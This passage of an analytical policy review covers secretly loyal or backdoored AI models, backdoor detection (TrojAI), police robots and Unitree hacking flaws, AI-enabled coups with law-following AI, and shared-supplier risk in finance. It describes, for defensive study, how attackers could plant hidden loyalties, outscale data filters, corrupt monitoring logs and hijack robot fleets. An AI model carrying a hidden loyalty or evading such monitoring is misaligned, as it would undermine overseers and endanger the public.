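Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote the IAPS report, also makes the best case for optimism. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (May 2026), he argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model picks up bad goals by accident during training.

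He sets three conditions for catastrophe. The model must learn the loyalty the attacker intended, be able to conceal it, and have enough ability and access to do great harm. He thinks AI has met the first condition or soon will. A model trained to favour one dictator might instead come to favour dictators in general, which testers would notice, but he sees little evidence that this risk will deter attackers. He thinks AI will meet the third condition once it can carry out AI research by itself, which would allow a loyal model to pass its loyalty on. He is least sure about concealment, because a company can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it any private means of communication, which is more than a spy agency can do with a suspected double agent.

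Banerjee's essay gives five reasons why defenders have an advantage:

1. Defenders with equal skill and computing power can use the attacker's own method on a test model and learn what traces it leaves. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because it shows only that a means of detection might exist.
2. An attacker will probably tell an AI research assistant to do the technical work. Companies can therefore watch what people ask their AI systems to do, which is easier than understanding everything a very capable AI does.
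3. One attacker is unlikely to get into every leading company, so models from different companies can check each other's work. Misalignment might affect all of them at once.
4. If investigators trace a loyalty to the person behind it, they can stop that person from trying again. Catching one misaligned model does nothing to prevent the next. Banerjee admits that foreign states are harder to shut out than individual employees.
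5. A secret loyalty must favour somebody, and the list of plausible masters is short. He counts about 25 people of high priority, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training systems.

The second reason fits badly with Banerjee's own account of who might compromise a model. He worries most about states and company leaders, and says that senior executives can bypass monitoring. Logging employees' requests won't catch a chief executive who can turn the logging off. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* points out that an attacker with access to the training process could corrupt the monitoring system too. The logs would need to be kept where the company's leaders can't alter them.

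The third reason is stronger, but it depends on how the attacker got in. An insider at one company can't corrupt its competitors' models, but text planted on the public web might end up in every company's training data. Suppose a government asks three companies' models the same question and follows the majority answer, and each model has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 0.03 percent. If a tenth of the risk comes from training text that all three companies used, that chance rises to about 0.12 percent, which is still far lower than the 1 percent risk of relying on one model. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, which would leave no equally capable model to check its work.

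A short list of suspects gives auditors somewhere to start, but *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that auditors who only question a model can miss a narrow hidden loyalty.

All five reasons compare secret loyalty with misalignment, so Banerjee could be right about every one and the risk of secret loyalty could still be too high for a hospital or a power company. He acknowledges this, and he isn't confident that the leading companies have the monitoring and security his argument needs. In an earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, he also argued that a sensible attacker would wait for models that could pass a loyalty on to later models without help, because until then he would have to repeat the crime with each new model and might get caught. If he is right, even firm proof that today's models are clean would be weak evidence about the models of a few years from now.

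### What can limit the probability

To corrupt a model, an attacker has to get past the controls on its training and then any later inspection. Evidence about each step can put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, which test scores and years without an incident can't do.

Data provenance is a record of where each piece of training data came from and what the company did to it. Investigators who find a planted document can use this record to trace which models trained on it. Checking the data itself can also work. In the *Narrow Secret Loyalty* experiments, a language model that reviewed samples of the training conversations picked out planted examples, though less precisely when they were more diluted. The main difficulty is scale. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker can get past a filter that catches 99.9 percent of planted text by planting a thousand times as much,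 or about 250,000 documents instead of 250. That is still a tiny fraction of the largest models' training text. Their calculation assumes that the gibberish result holds for much larger models, which nobody has shown.

To address the threat from insiders, access records should show who changed the training data or the model, who approved the change, and whether the model in service is identical to the one that passed inspection. A digital fingerprint of the model's files can confirm that the two are identical. Requiring two people to approve every change can greatly reduce the risk. If 200 employees can each alter the training data alone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of working for an attacker, the chance that at least one of them does is about 2 percent, nearly three times the hospitals' break-even probability of 0.7 percent. With two-person approval, an attacker needs two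 of the 200, and the chance falls to about 0.02 percent. But that assumes each person's risk is independent, and a spy agency that has recruited one employee may use him to recruit another.

Independent inspectors can examine the model's parameters as well as its answers. The best evidence about how well such inspection works comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes detectors that perfectly separated clean language models from corrupted ones when the backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with a different kind of language model, weaker backdoors affected most detectors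 only slightly.

False alarms were a constant problem, because clean models can pick up accidental weaknesses that look like backdoors. If 1 in 100 models is corrupted, a detector that catches 90 percent of the corrupted models and wrongly flags 10 percent of the clean ones will raise 11 false alarms for every corrupted model it catches. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty, and that the programme didn't cover models with more than seven billion parameters. The leading models are many times larger. Since inspectors can't certify such a model as clean, Banerjee and Aarne recommend running it as though it might be corrupted, with limited authority and constant checks on what it does. These precautions mostly reduce the loss from a compromise, whereas inspection reduces its probability.

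Attack exercises are the most useful source of numbers, because they don't require waiting for a real attack. The IAPS report proposes that American intelligence staff try to break into AI companies' systems while private security firms try to poison leading models. Inspectors who don't know which models are corrupted could then try to identify the corrupted ones. If they found all of 30 planted backdoors, the 3/n rule would put their miss rate below about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose break-in tests and access records also support an upper limit of 5 percent on the yearly chance that somebody corrupts the hospitals' model. The chance that a corrupted model gets into service would then be at most about 0.5 percent a year, just under the break-even probability.

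These limits hold only for attackers no more skilled than the exercise team. If the team plants only strong backdoors like those TrojAI's detectors found easily, a perfect score will be little evidence that the inspectors can find subtler ones. The team should also plant weak backdoors and narrow loyalties, and repeat the exercise whenever the developer changes its training methods or researchers publish a new form of attack.

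## Police robots and officers who can refuse orders

In July 2016, police in Dallas killed Micah Johnson, who had shot five officers dead, by sending in a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of explosive. American police had never deliberately used a robot to kill, according to the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh in *Policing Police Robots* (2016). A person steered the robot by remote control, so it made no decisions. But it had far more authority than a speed camera, since it could go to where a man was hiding and hurt him.

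Most police robots do more routine work. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes machines that patrol streets, survey accident sites and look for missing people. Drones in Chula Vista, California, had responded to more than 16,000 calls since 2018. Officers control many police robots remotely, while others can patrol without supervision. This difference affects how much force a robot is likely to use, because an officer controlling one remotely may be frightened or angry.

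### The case for a machine with no life to lose

An officer facing an armed suspect may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. American courts allow for this by asking whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. Joh writes that in practice they defer heavily to officers who say they feared for their lives, even if the fear proves mistaken. A robot has no life to lose, so it can wait outside a door for six hours, or go up to the suspect and show its operator whether he is holding a gun or a phone. Joh adds that an artificially intelligent machine doesn't feel anger or disgust or take offence, so it might make split-second decisions more reliably than a person.

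The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a similar argument about war. A military robot need not put its own survival first, so its designers can make it hold fire when the target is uncertain and build the laws of war into its controls.

Supporters can point to some encouraging incidents. Welinder's *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* describes a 2014 standoff in Albuquerque, where a man with a gun barricaded himself in a motel room and surrendered after police used a robot to release a chemical agent inside. She argues that robots could make threats to officers less immediate, so that more suspects would live to have a fair trial. Isaacs and colleagues report that the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker in 2016. Joh quotes Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law, who called even the Dallas operation "a creative solution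 to a very challenging problem".

An officer outside a building is plainly safer than one inside it, but the claim that robots will hurt fewer suspects is a prediction based on a few unusual incidents. Researchers could test it by giving robots to some police districts before others and comparing the injuries. New York's staged introduction of speed cameras allowed a similar comparison. If 5 percent of armed standoffs now end in a death and robots halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 standoffs with robots and 900 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

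The claim that robots will follow the rules is weaker still. Calo lists "emergence" among the qualities that set robots apart from other technology, and Joh explains that robots with artificial intelligence may behave in ways their makers can't predict or even explain afterwards. A robot will follow a fixed rule, but no fixed rule is enough to determine whether a man reaching into his jacket wants a gun or his wallet. To judge this, the robot would need a learned model, which would bring back much of the unpredictability the rule was supposed to remove.

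### Why safer officers could mean more force

A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, written after the Dallas killing, argues that robots could make police more violent. It draws on the psychologist Joshua Greene's experiments with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone sacrifices one other person. In these experiments, 31 percent of people said they would push that person off a footbridge by hand, while 63 percent said they would do it from a distance with a switch. If distance makes killing easier, officers with a robot might kill a suspect they would otherwise have tried to persuade to surrender.

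The experiment is a poor model of a police standoff because participants answered a hypothetical question and nobody was threatening them. A commenter on the post argues the opposite, that taking the operator away from the scene removes the pressure to shoot before being shot. Both effects are plausible and may well occur together, but nobody has measured which is larger.

Robots could also make each assault less deadly and still increase the number of deaths. Suppose a police force has 100 standoffs a year, storms the building in 20 of them and kills someone in 4 of those assaults. With robots, the share of assaults that end in a death falls from one in five to one in ten. But because no officer is at risk, commanders order 60 assaults, and 6 people die. Weapons meant to be less lethal don't remove this problem, since Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police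 used Tasers.

Police and manufacturers have already shown interest in robots that use force. Isaacs and colleagues report that San Francisco approved a proposal to let its police deploy such robots, then revoked it after public backlash. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a drone armed with one and later paused the project.

A city could preserve much of the benefit with a law that lets its robots use force only to protect people. Joh observes that if the law treats a robot merely as property, police shouldn't let it defend itself against a person, because life takes legal priority over property. Under this rule, if a suspect fired at the robot, the city would lose a machine, and commanders couldn't justify killing him by saying that the robot was in danger.

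### Enforcing every law every time

Consistency can be unjust even if a robot never touches anybody. Many police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen, partly from records of past arrests. Joh worries about such software directing patrol robots. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal amounts of petty crime, but police have made more arrests in one, so the software sends 70 robots there and 30 to the other. If each robot records ten offences, the first neighbourhood will have 700 and the second 300. These records will appear to confirm the software's prediction, and it will send the robots out in the same proportions next year. Like speed cameras, the robots treat everyone they see alike, but the overall result is unequal.

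Robots may also enforce laws that officers sensibly ignore. An officer who sees an old man drinking a beer on his front steps can walk on, even if the city bans drinking in public. A robot that reported every offence would get him fined each night. Joh suggests that a tireless, interconnected force of such machines could make a neighbourhood feel occupied.

Discretion also lets officers act on prejudice, as Chicago's traffic stops suggest, so their freedom to ignore an offence harms some people. But legislators have written many minor offences in broad terms, expecting officers to use common sense. Before a city uses machines to enforce those laws, it should decide which ones it is willing to enforce every time, and repeal or narrow the rest.

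### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Joh warned in 2016 that hackers would probably be able to interfere with armed robots. Some of the best evidence since then comes from unarmed robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. In April 2025, Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* reported that security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a remote-access channel in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Outsiders could use it to see where the dogs were and watch live video from any that were online. They could also take full control of a dog if its owner had kept the factory password. The researchers found that dogs at universities including MIT and Princeton could have been vulnerable at some point.

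Makris told Axios that they couldn't say whether Unitree had intended to spy on its customers or had just been sloppy. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House committee on China, called the channel intentional. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained a management key for an outside company's service, that it had shut the service down, and that its newer models were unaffected.

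Five months later the same researchers disclosed a more serious flaw in those newer models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could automatically find and infect others nearby. To IEEE Spectrum's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid robot.

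Makris was particularly concerned about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who he said had begun testing a Go2. He said the researchers tried to warn the police before going public but were ignored. He is the only source for that account. The researchers contacted Unitree in May, and he said the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

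TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* doubts that the flaw would cause an epidemic among robots, because real robots run different software versions, sit on separate networks and are often far apart. The outcome depends on how many others each infected robot infects. If the average is 0.8, one infection leads to about five in total and the outbreak dies out. If it is 1.5, the outbreak grows until it starts to run out of robots to infect. The average is probably low today because robots are scattered. But a police force with 200 robots might charge them side by side in one garage every night, where a flaw that spreads by Bluetooth could easily pass between them.

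More flaws have appeared since. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes another Bluetooth takeover of the G1, which the researcher Olivier Laflamme published in August 2026. It was one of two flaws he found in the robot, and both require an attacker to be nearby (Laskov, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, 2026). OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) rates a flaw in some versions of the Go2 at 9.4 out of 10 for severity, though nobody is known to have exploited it. Unitree's robots are not necessarily less secure than others. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get. Competitors may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

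So far, police robots mostly carry cameras, and an attacker who hacked one could do little more than spy, vandalise or knock somebody over. That may change. In October 2026, Unitree released a teaser for a bodyguard robot (Landymore, *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot*, 2026).

Nobody can work out a break-even probability for armed police robots, because nobody has measured their routine gain. But the formula also shows how large that gain must be. Suppose a country has 1,000 armed robots, a hijacker could kill 200 people before officers disabled them, and security experts put the chance of a hijacking at up to 5 percent a year. The robots would have to prevent at least 0.05 × 200 = 10 deaths a year to outweigh that risk. This calculation leaves out the chance that somebody turns the human police against the public, which matters more for a police force than for most organisations.

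### The people a coup needs

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the army, the police, other security services and the civil service. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), point out that the people in these organisations can refuse to help him. Some will refuse on principle, and others because an officer who knowingly violates people's rights can later go to prison, even if his boss ordered it.

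People who can refuse orders often obey them anyway. Forethought cites a figure of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and these needed soldiers who were willing to take part or at least stand aside. In 1942, before a German police battalion massacred Jews in a Polish town, its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the battalion, estimates that at least 80 percent of those called on to shoot kept shooting.

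Even rare refusals can be a strong protection when a plot needs many people. Suppose a leader needs 20 police commanders to help him, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. If he needs 50 commanders, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

Real commanders watch each other, and Forethought notes that coups often succeed because the plotters create the impression that they have already won, which discourages others from resisting. If the plotters manage this in one attempt out of four, and everybody then obeys, the overall chance of success with 20 commanders rises from 12 to 34 percent. But the record of past coups probably understates how much refusal helps, because a leader who sounds out two generals and drops the idea when they seem unwilling will not appear in any list of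 failed coups.

### How a few people could do without them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection altogether:

1. Anyone who seizes power today depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. AI-controlled robots will become good enough to replace soldiers completely, and countries will adopt them quickly for fear of falling behind their rivals.
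3. A person who controls enough of these robots will not need anyone else's consent.
4. "Enough" may be a small part of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could prevent the rest from intervening.

They describe several ways to gain that control. In the simplest, the robots are openly loyal to a leader. During an international crisis, officials might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling what the robots should do if the two conflict. The head of state could later order the robots to surround the parliament and give them a carefully written legal justification, which they accept. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the government bought the robots.

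Robots could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that developed their AI. Researchers have so far trained only simple secret loyalties into models, and these fall far short of what a coup would need.

In the hacking scenario, the robots obey the right people until an attacker takes control. If one developer's AI designed most of the robots' systems in a hurry and reused the same software, the attacker might only need to exploit a few flaws, rather than break into hundreds of different systems at once. The attacker could then shut down some robots and use the rest.

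History supports the first and last steps well. The second depends on AI much more capable than today's, as Forethought acknowledges, and the robot dogs that police now use could not replace a riot squad. The third step leaves out the workers a robot army would still need, such as mechanics, power workers and drivers, who could refuse to work. Forethought answers that AI would replace many of them too. That would require automating a large part of the economy, so the full threat is probably further off than the military part alone.

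A weaker version could arrive much sooner. If robots took over four-fifths of a city's riot policing, a mayor or minister who wanted to break up lawful protests would need only a fifth as many willing officers. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. Police deal almost entirely with those citizens, so this would rule out nearly every use of a police robot that decides for itself when to shoot.

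### Robots that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building the refusal into the machines. They define a law-following AI as one that serves the person it works for but will not break the law for that person. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only to keep its boss out of trouble. Earlier proposals tried to translate a few laws into computer code, whereas theirs relies on current models' ability to read statutes and court rulings and reason about how they apply. They write about AI that works through computers, including agents that issue orders to soldiers or operate military drones.

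They illustrate the problem with a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. But an AI warden that did the same would not count as a "person" under the relevant statute. If the state has immunity and the AI deceived the medical staff, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. So the government would lose both an employee who might have refused and much of the threat of punishment that encourages people to refuse.

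O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to test whether an AI agent follows the law before using it in a role where breaking the law would be especially dangerous. They are less certain about private companies. They also don't expect agents to obey every law, and they care far more about constitutional and criminal law than about jaywalking.

A police robot could be better than a human officer at refusing illegal orders. It has no family for a dictator to threaten and no pension to lose, and peer pressure wouldn't sway it. It could also look up the law in seconds, whereas a young officer facing a crowd may not know whether an order is legal.

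The proposal has serious weaknesses, some of which its authors admit. Present training methods give no strong guarantee that a model will follow the law, and they often fail in current models. Tests before deployment can miss such failures, as the Claude incidents showed.

It is also unclear who should decide what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an AI relying on its own reading might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. The AI could instead predict what a court would decide, but Forethought points out that robots that always defer to a committee would give it the means to stage a coup. If a supreme court baselessly declared itself the government, human soldiers would probably ignore it, and the robots should too.

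A robot that follows the law perfectly won't stop a government that changes the law first. A parliament under a leader's control could make peaceful protest a crime and authorise police to shoot protesters. The robot might comply unless the constitution forbade it. Some human officers would refuse because they think it is wrong to shoot unarmed people, even if the law allowed it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to morality as a standard for AI because voters have some say in the law and none in the values of a technology company. That is a good reason in a working democracy, but it no longer holds if a coup takes away voters' say in the law.

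### One change can remove every refusal

A police force of law-following robots is also much easier to corrupt all at once than a human force, because nobody can retrain thousands of officers overnight. Forethought notes that any further training could produce a model that acts against its original rules. A leader who controlled the update system might therefore need only one new version to make every robot carry out illegal orders.

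In the earlier example, the leader had a 12 percent chance of getting all 20 independent human commanders to obey. Suppose 20 groups of robots running the same model replace them. The robots refuse every time if the model is intact, but all 20 groups obey if the leader manages to alter it. They are the better protection if he has less than a 12 percent chance of doing so. If he would have needed 50 human commanders, that limit falls to 0.5 percent. It would be very hard to show that the model is that secure against a leader who appoints the people in charge of updates.

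The comparison still makes the robots look safer than they are, because it assumes that the leader makes only one attempt, whether with robots or human officers. Asking human commanders to follow unlawful orders is dangerous for the leader, but like any attacker with a private copy of the model, he could test such orders on it until it accepted one.

Protecting the robots' ability to refuse orders therefore means preventing the leader from controlling or changing the model. Updates could require approval from both a court and a parliamentary committee, which could also regularly check the digital fingerprint of the software in use. Forethought also recommends an off-switch that works without the AI's cooperation. The switch would be useful if the robots turned against the public, but plotters who seized it could disable the robots that remained loyal.

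### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no supplier can corrupt enough of them to stage a coup. It recognises that this will fail if every supplier uses AI from the same developer, because that developer could corrupt all the systems. The government therefore needs independent AI developers as well as independent robot makers.

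Splitting a robot fleet among suppliers usually makes disasters smaller but more frequent. Its effect on coups depends on how many robots the plotters need. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of a country's police robots, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being corrupted in a given year. If a coup needs half the robots, the plotters must corrupt at least two suppliers, and the yearly chance of that is about 0.03 percent. If a coup needs only a quarter of the robots, one corrupted supplier is enough, and the chance rises to nearly 3 percent. Past coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, so a government can't assume that three suppliers are enough. It would also have to make sure that the uncorrupted robots, or human forces, would oppose the corrupted ones.

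Buying robots from more suppliers does not constrain a leader who lawfully commands the whole fleet, because robots from every supplier will obey him. To address this, Forethought suggests dividing command, either by putting small groups of robots under different officers or by requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. The table compares these measures with built-in refusal.

| How someone gains control | Robots refuse unlawful orders | Several independent suppliers | Many officers share command |
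|---|---|---|---|
| A leader commands openly loyal robots | Helps, unless he can have them retrained | No help, since all of them obey him | Helps, if enough officers would refuse |
| A developer builds in a secret loyalty | Little help, since the loyalty can override the refusal | Helps, if no developer controls enough robots for a coup | Little help, since the robots can ignore their officers |
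| An attacker hacks the robots | Little help, since he can change the software | Helps, if the suppliers have no flaw in common | Little help, since he bypasses the officers |

O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of an outright ban on government AI agents because citizens would lose the benefits, rival countries might use them anyway, and officials may need trusted AI to supervise untrusted AI. These arguments are stronger for tax offices and regulators than for armed police robots, whose benefits nobody has yet measured.

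A police department could get most of the likely benefit of robots without letting them decide whether to use force. The robot in Albuquerque was useful because it could enter the room in place of an officer, which didn't require it to choose when to release the gas. The department should also work out how many people would have to cooperate before its robots could act against a peaceful crowd. The answer may be one if a single commander can send out all 200 robots. If 20 local officers each had to release ten, the commander would need all 20 to agree before using the whole fleet.

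## Banks and markets that share the same AI suppliers

Dividing police robots among several suppliers can stop one corrupted company from controlling enough of them for a coup. Finance has less of this protection than its thousands of separate banks, insurers and funds suggest, because many of them rent computing from the same few cloud companies and increasingly buy AI models from the same few developers. A fault or an attack at one of these suppliers can affect dozens of competing firms at once.

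### The gain, and how much AI acts alone

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial regulators. Its consultation paper *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how firms hope to use AI to spot fraudulent payments, judge loan applications using more data, check customers' identities and take over repetitive work in which clerks make mistakes. Firms have reported faster and more accurate identity checks, but these self-reports are weak evidence.

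The US Treasury said that machine learning helped it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. That total includes whatever investigators would have recovered without the software, so only the rest counts as routine gain. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams made a cleaner comparison in a randomised experiment on car loans. Loans that an algorithm approved earned the lender about 10 percent more profit than loans that staff approved. Profit is still an imperfect measure of the gain, because it can rise without borrowers being any better off.

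Most of this AI still gives advice or works under supervision. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms in 2024, three-quarters already used AI. About 55 percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Outside companies supplied the AI for a third of the uses. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of all the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers named.

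The survey predates most AI agents, so the 2 percent figure is probably too low by now. Even so, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) found that trading firms used their more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, not to trade on its own. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours without supervision, but thought agents that run longer were not ready because of security concerns. For now, banks depend heavily on a few suppliers but give AI little authority to act alone, so outages and break-ins are a more pressing danger than widespread rogue trading by AI.

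### How separate firms come to lose together

Firms that rely on the same supplier can fail together. Suppose a shopper carries cards from two banks, and each bank's payments fail for one day a year. If the failures are independent, both cards will stop working on the same day about once in 365 years. If both banks use the same data centre and it causes all their failures, this will happen once a year, even though each bank is as reliable as before. The shopper can still pay when one bank fails but not when both do, so harm grows faster than the number of banks affected, which is when splitting a service among independent suppliers reduces the expected loss.

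Firms can also share a model's mistakes even when every computer is working. If five lenders use the same model on the same data and one refuses a creditworthy applicant, the other four will too, so the applicant gains nothing by applying elsewhere. Using five different developers may not help much, because their models often get the same questions wrong.

Trading adds another danger, because each firm's decision changes the prices that the others see. Suppose that 20 funds each hold £1 billion of the same bond, that each fund's AI agent has a 10 percent chance of selling its whole holding after bad news, and that buyers can absorb £5 billion of sales without a crash. If the agents decide independently, sales will exceed that amount about 1 percent of the time, usually by a billion or two. If the agents all run one model and always make the same decision, there is a 10 percent chance that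 they will try to sell £20 billion at once. Falling prices could then prompt a second round of sales. Average initial sales are £2 billion in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the added risk.

None of this requires an attacker. Consider an AI model that screens payments for fraud at 30 banks:

- In an accident, the supplier's data centre loses power and the screening stops. Everybody notices within minutes.
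- In an honest but correlated error, the model works as its makers intended but treats the spending of newly arrived refugees as suspicious. All 30 banks freeze their accounts, and the pattern appears in the complaints or the statistics.
- In a compromise, a thief alters the model so that it approves payments to accounts he controls. Every other payment gets the usual treatment, so the banks may notice nothing until customers report missing money.

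Banks can use past outages and tests on old cases to estimate how often the first two will happen, but not the third. Accidents still help banks estimate how large the loss from a compromise would be, because they show how many firms one supplier can bring down and how long those firms take to recover.

### Accidents on record

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, technicians had installed new code on seven of its eight servers for handling certain customer orders. The eighth still had an old function, which the new orders activated. The function did not register that the orders had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. While trying to fix the problem, staff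 removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to them.

Knight was using conventional software, and the loss fell mostly on one firm, but the case shows how expensive a few minutes of unsupervised trading can be. The firm lost an average of $10 million a minute while its engineers looked for the cause. They had every reason to stop the trades and full access to the machines, so a firm whose attacker had locked out the engineers could expect to lose more.

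A fault in shared software spreads much further. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines would not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Banks, airlines and hospitals in many countries had trusted CrowdStrike to update their computers automatically. An attacker would want the same kind of access, and a malicious update could go unnoticed because it need not crash anything.

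On 20 October 2026 a Google Cloud outage in London disrupted several British banks. Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026) attributes it to a power outage. The Straits Times' *Google Cloud services face outage in London* (2026) reports that most services at Revolut, a digital bank, were fully or partly unavailable, including card payments and cash withdrawals. Ingham's *Google Cloud outage in London hits Revolut, Lloyds and DPD* (2026) reports that customers of Lloyds, the delivery company DPD and the property website Rightmove also had trouble. A Revolut customer who kept a Lloyds card for emergencies may therefore have had less protection than she expected.

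A week later, the chair of the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the euro area, cited both the CrowdStrike and Revolut outages in a speech. In the speech, the Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, the chair argued that authorities should plan for times when prevention fails.

A bank can also lose access to a supplier's models for legal or political reasons. In 2026 Anthropic briefly suspended two of its models for all users after a US restriction on access. A bank that depended on either one would have needed a replacement at once, and a second data centre would not have helped because the model itself was unavailable. Banks should therefore plan for government orders and contract disputes as well as fires and hackers.

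### Why past attack rates are a poor guide

AI is also helping attackers strike more often and move faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue that the main danger to finance is the scale of attacks rather than new kinds of attack. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software can try it on many banks, and AI speeds up both the search for flaws and the attempts to exploit them. They cite CrowdStrike's finding that activity by attackers using AI rose 89 percent between 2024 and 2025. Attackers who got into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to move to another part of the network.

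The 89 percent figure does not necessarily mean that the total number of attacks rose, because existing criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have made anyway. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the figure, since it sells protection against such attacks. But tests of the models support the claim about speed. The Bank of England reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering problem in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, whereas a human expert needed about 12 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, also found that the leading models of spring 2026 could complete multi-stage attacks on simulated company networks. Nobody was defending those networks, so the results do not prove that a model could get into a well-guarded bank unnoticed.

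Modest increases in both the number of attacks and their chance of success can make an old estimate of the risk useless. Suppose attackers make ten serious attempts a year on a payment supplier, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of compromise is about 1 percent. If AI lets them make 50 attempts a year and raises each attempt's chance of success to 3 in 1,000, the yearly chance of compromise rises to about 14 percent. The supplier's customers could learn almost nothing about their risk in the year after the change from ten years without a compromise before it.

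Defenders have the same tools, and they often get them first. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the Bank. It had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. These repairs make the software safer in the long run, but every bank that uses the software has to install them, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes. They can then use the flaw against banks that have not yet installed the repair.

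Hurrying has its own risks, as CrowdStrike's customers learned. If a bank installs 200 updates a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, it will have such an outage about once in five years. If it has to install 20 times as many, it can expect four a year. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, makes this point about updates and concludes that authorities should expect simultaneous disruption at several firms more often. The Bank's report describes three possible futures, and updates become much more frequent in all of them:

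1. In the best case, defenders fix flaws as fast as attackers find them. Banks face constant operational strain and come to depend on a few AI developers for their defence.
2. In the middle case, large banks cope but smaller shared suppliers do not. An attack on one supplier, or its decision to shut down as a precaution, disrupts many banks.
3. In the worst case, dangerous models spread quickly and the backlog of unfixed flaws grows sharply. Attackers can hit payments, trading and settlement at several firms while suppliers are too busy to help them all.

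The middle case deserves the most attention from AI buyers, because a bank that does its own work well can still be harmed by a small software company it has barely heard of, and hiring more security staff will not prevent that.

### Where the authorities agree, and what they have not tested

The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (August 2026) warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. Andrew Bailey, who wrote the letter, called cyber risk the most immediate concern. According to the Board's announcement (Financial Stability Board, 2026), he asked firms to make sure they could recover from an attack and that their main technology suppliers were resilient.

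This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authorities read each other's work and many of the same test results. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, Breeden is his deputy, and the Bank's July report cites the IMF's analysis of shared suppliers. They may well be right about cyberattacks, where they can point to real outages and measured capabilities, but they have much less evidence for their warnings about AI agents trading alike.

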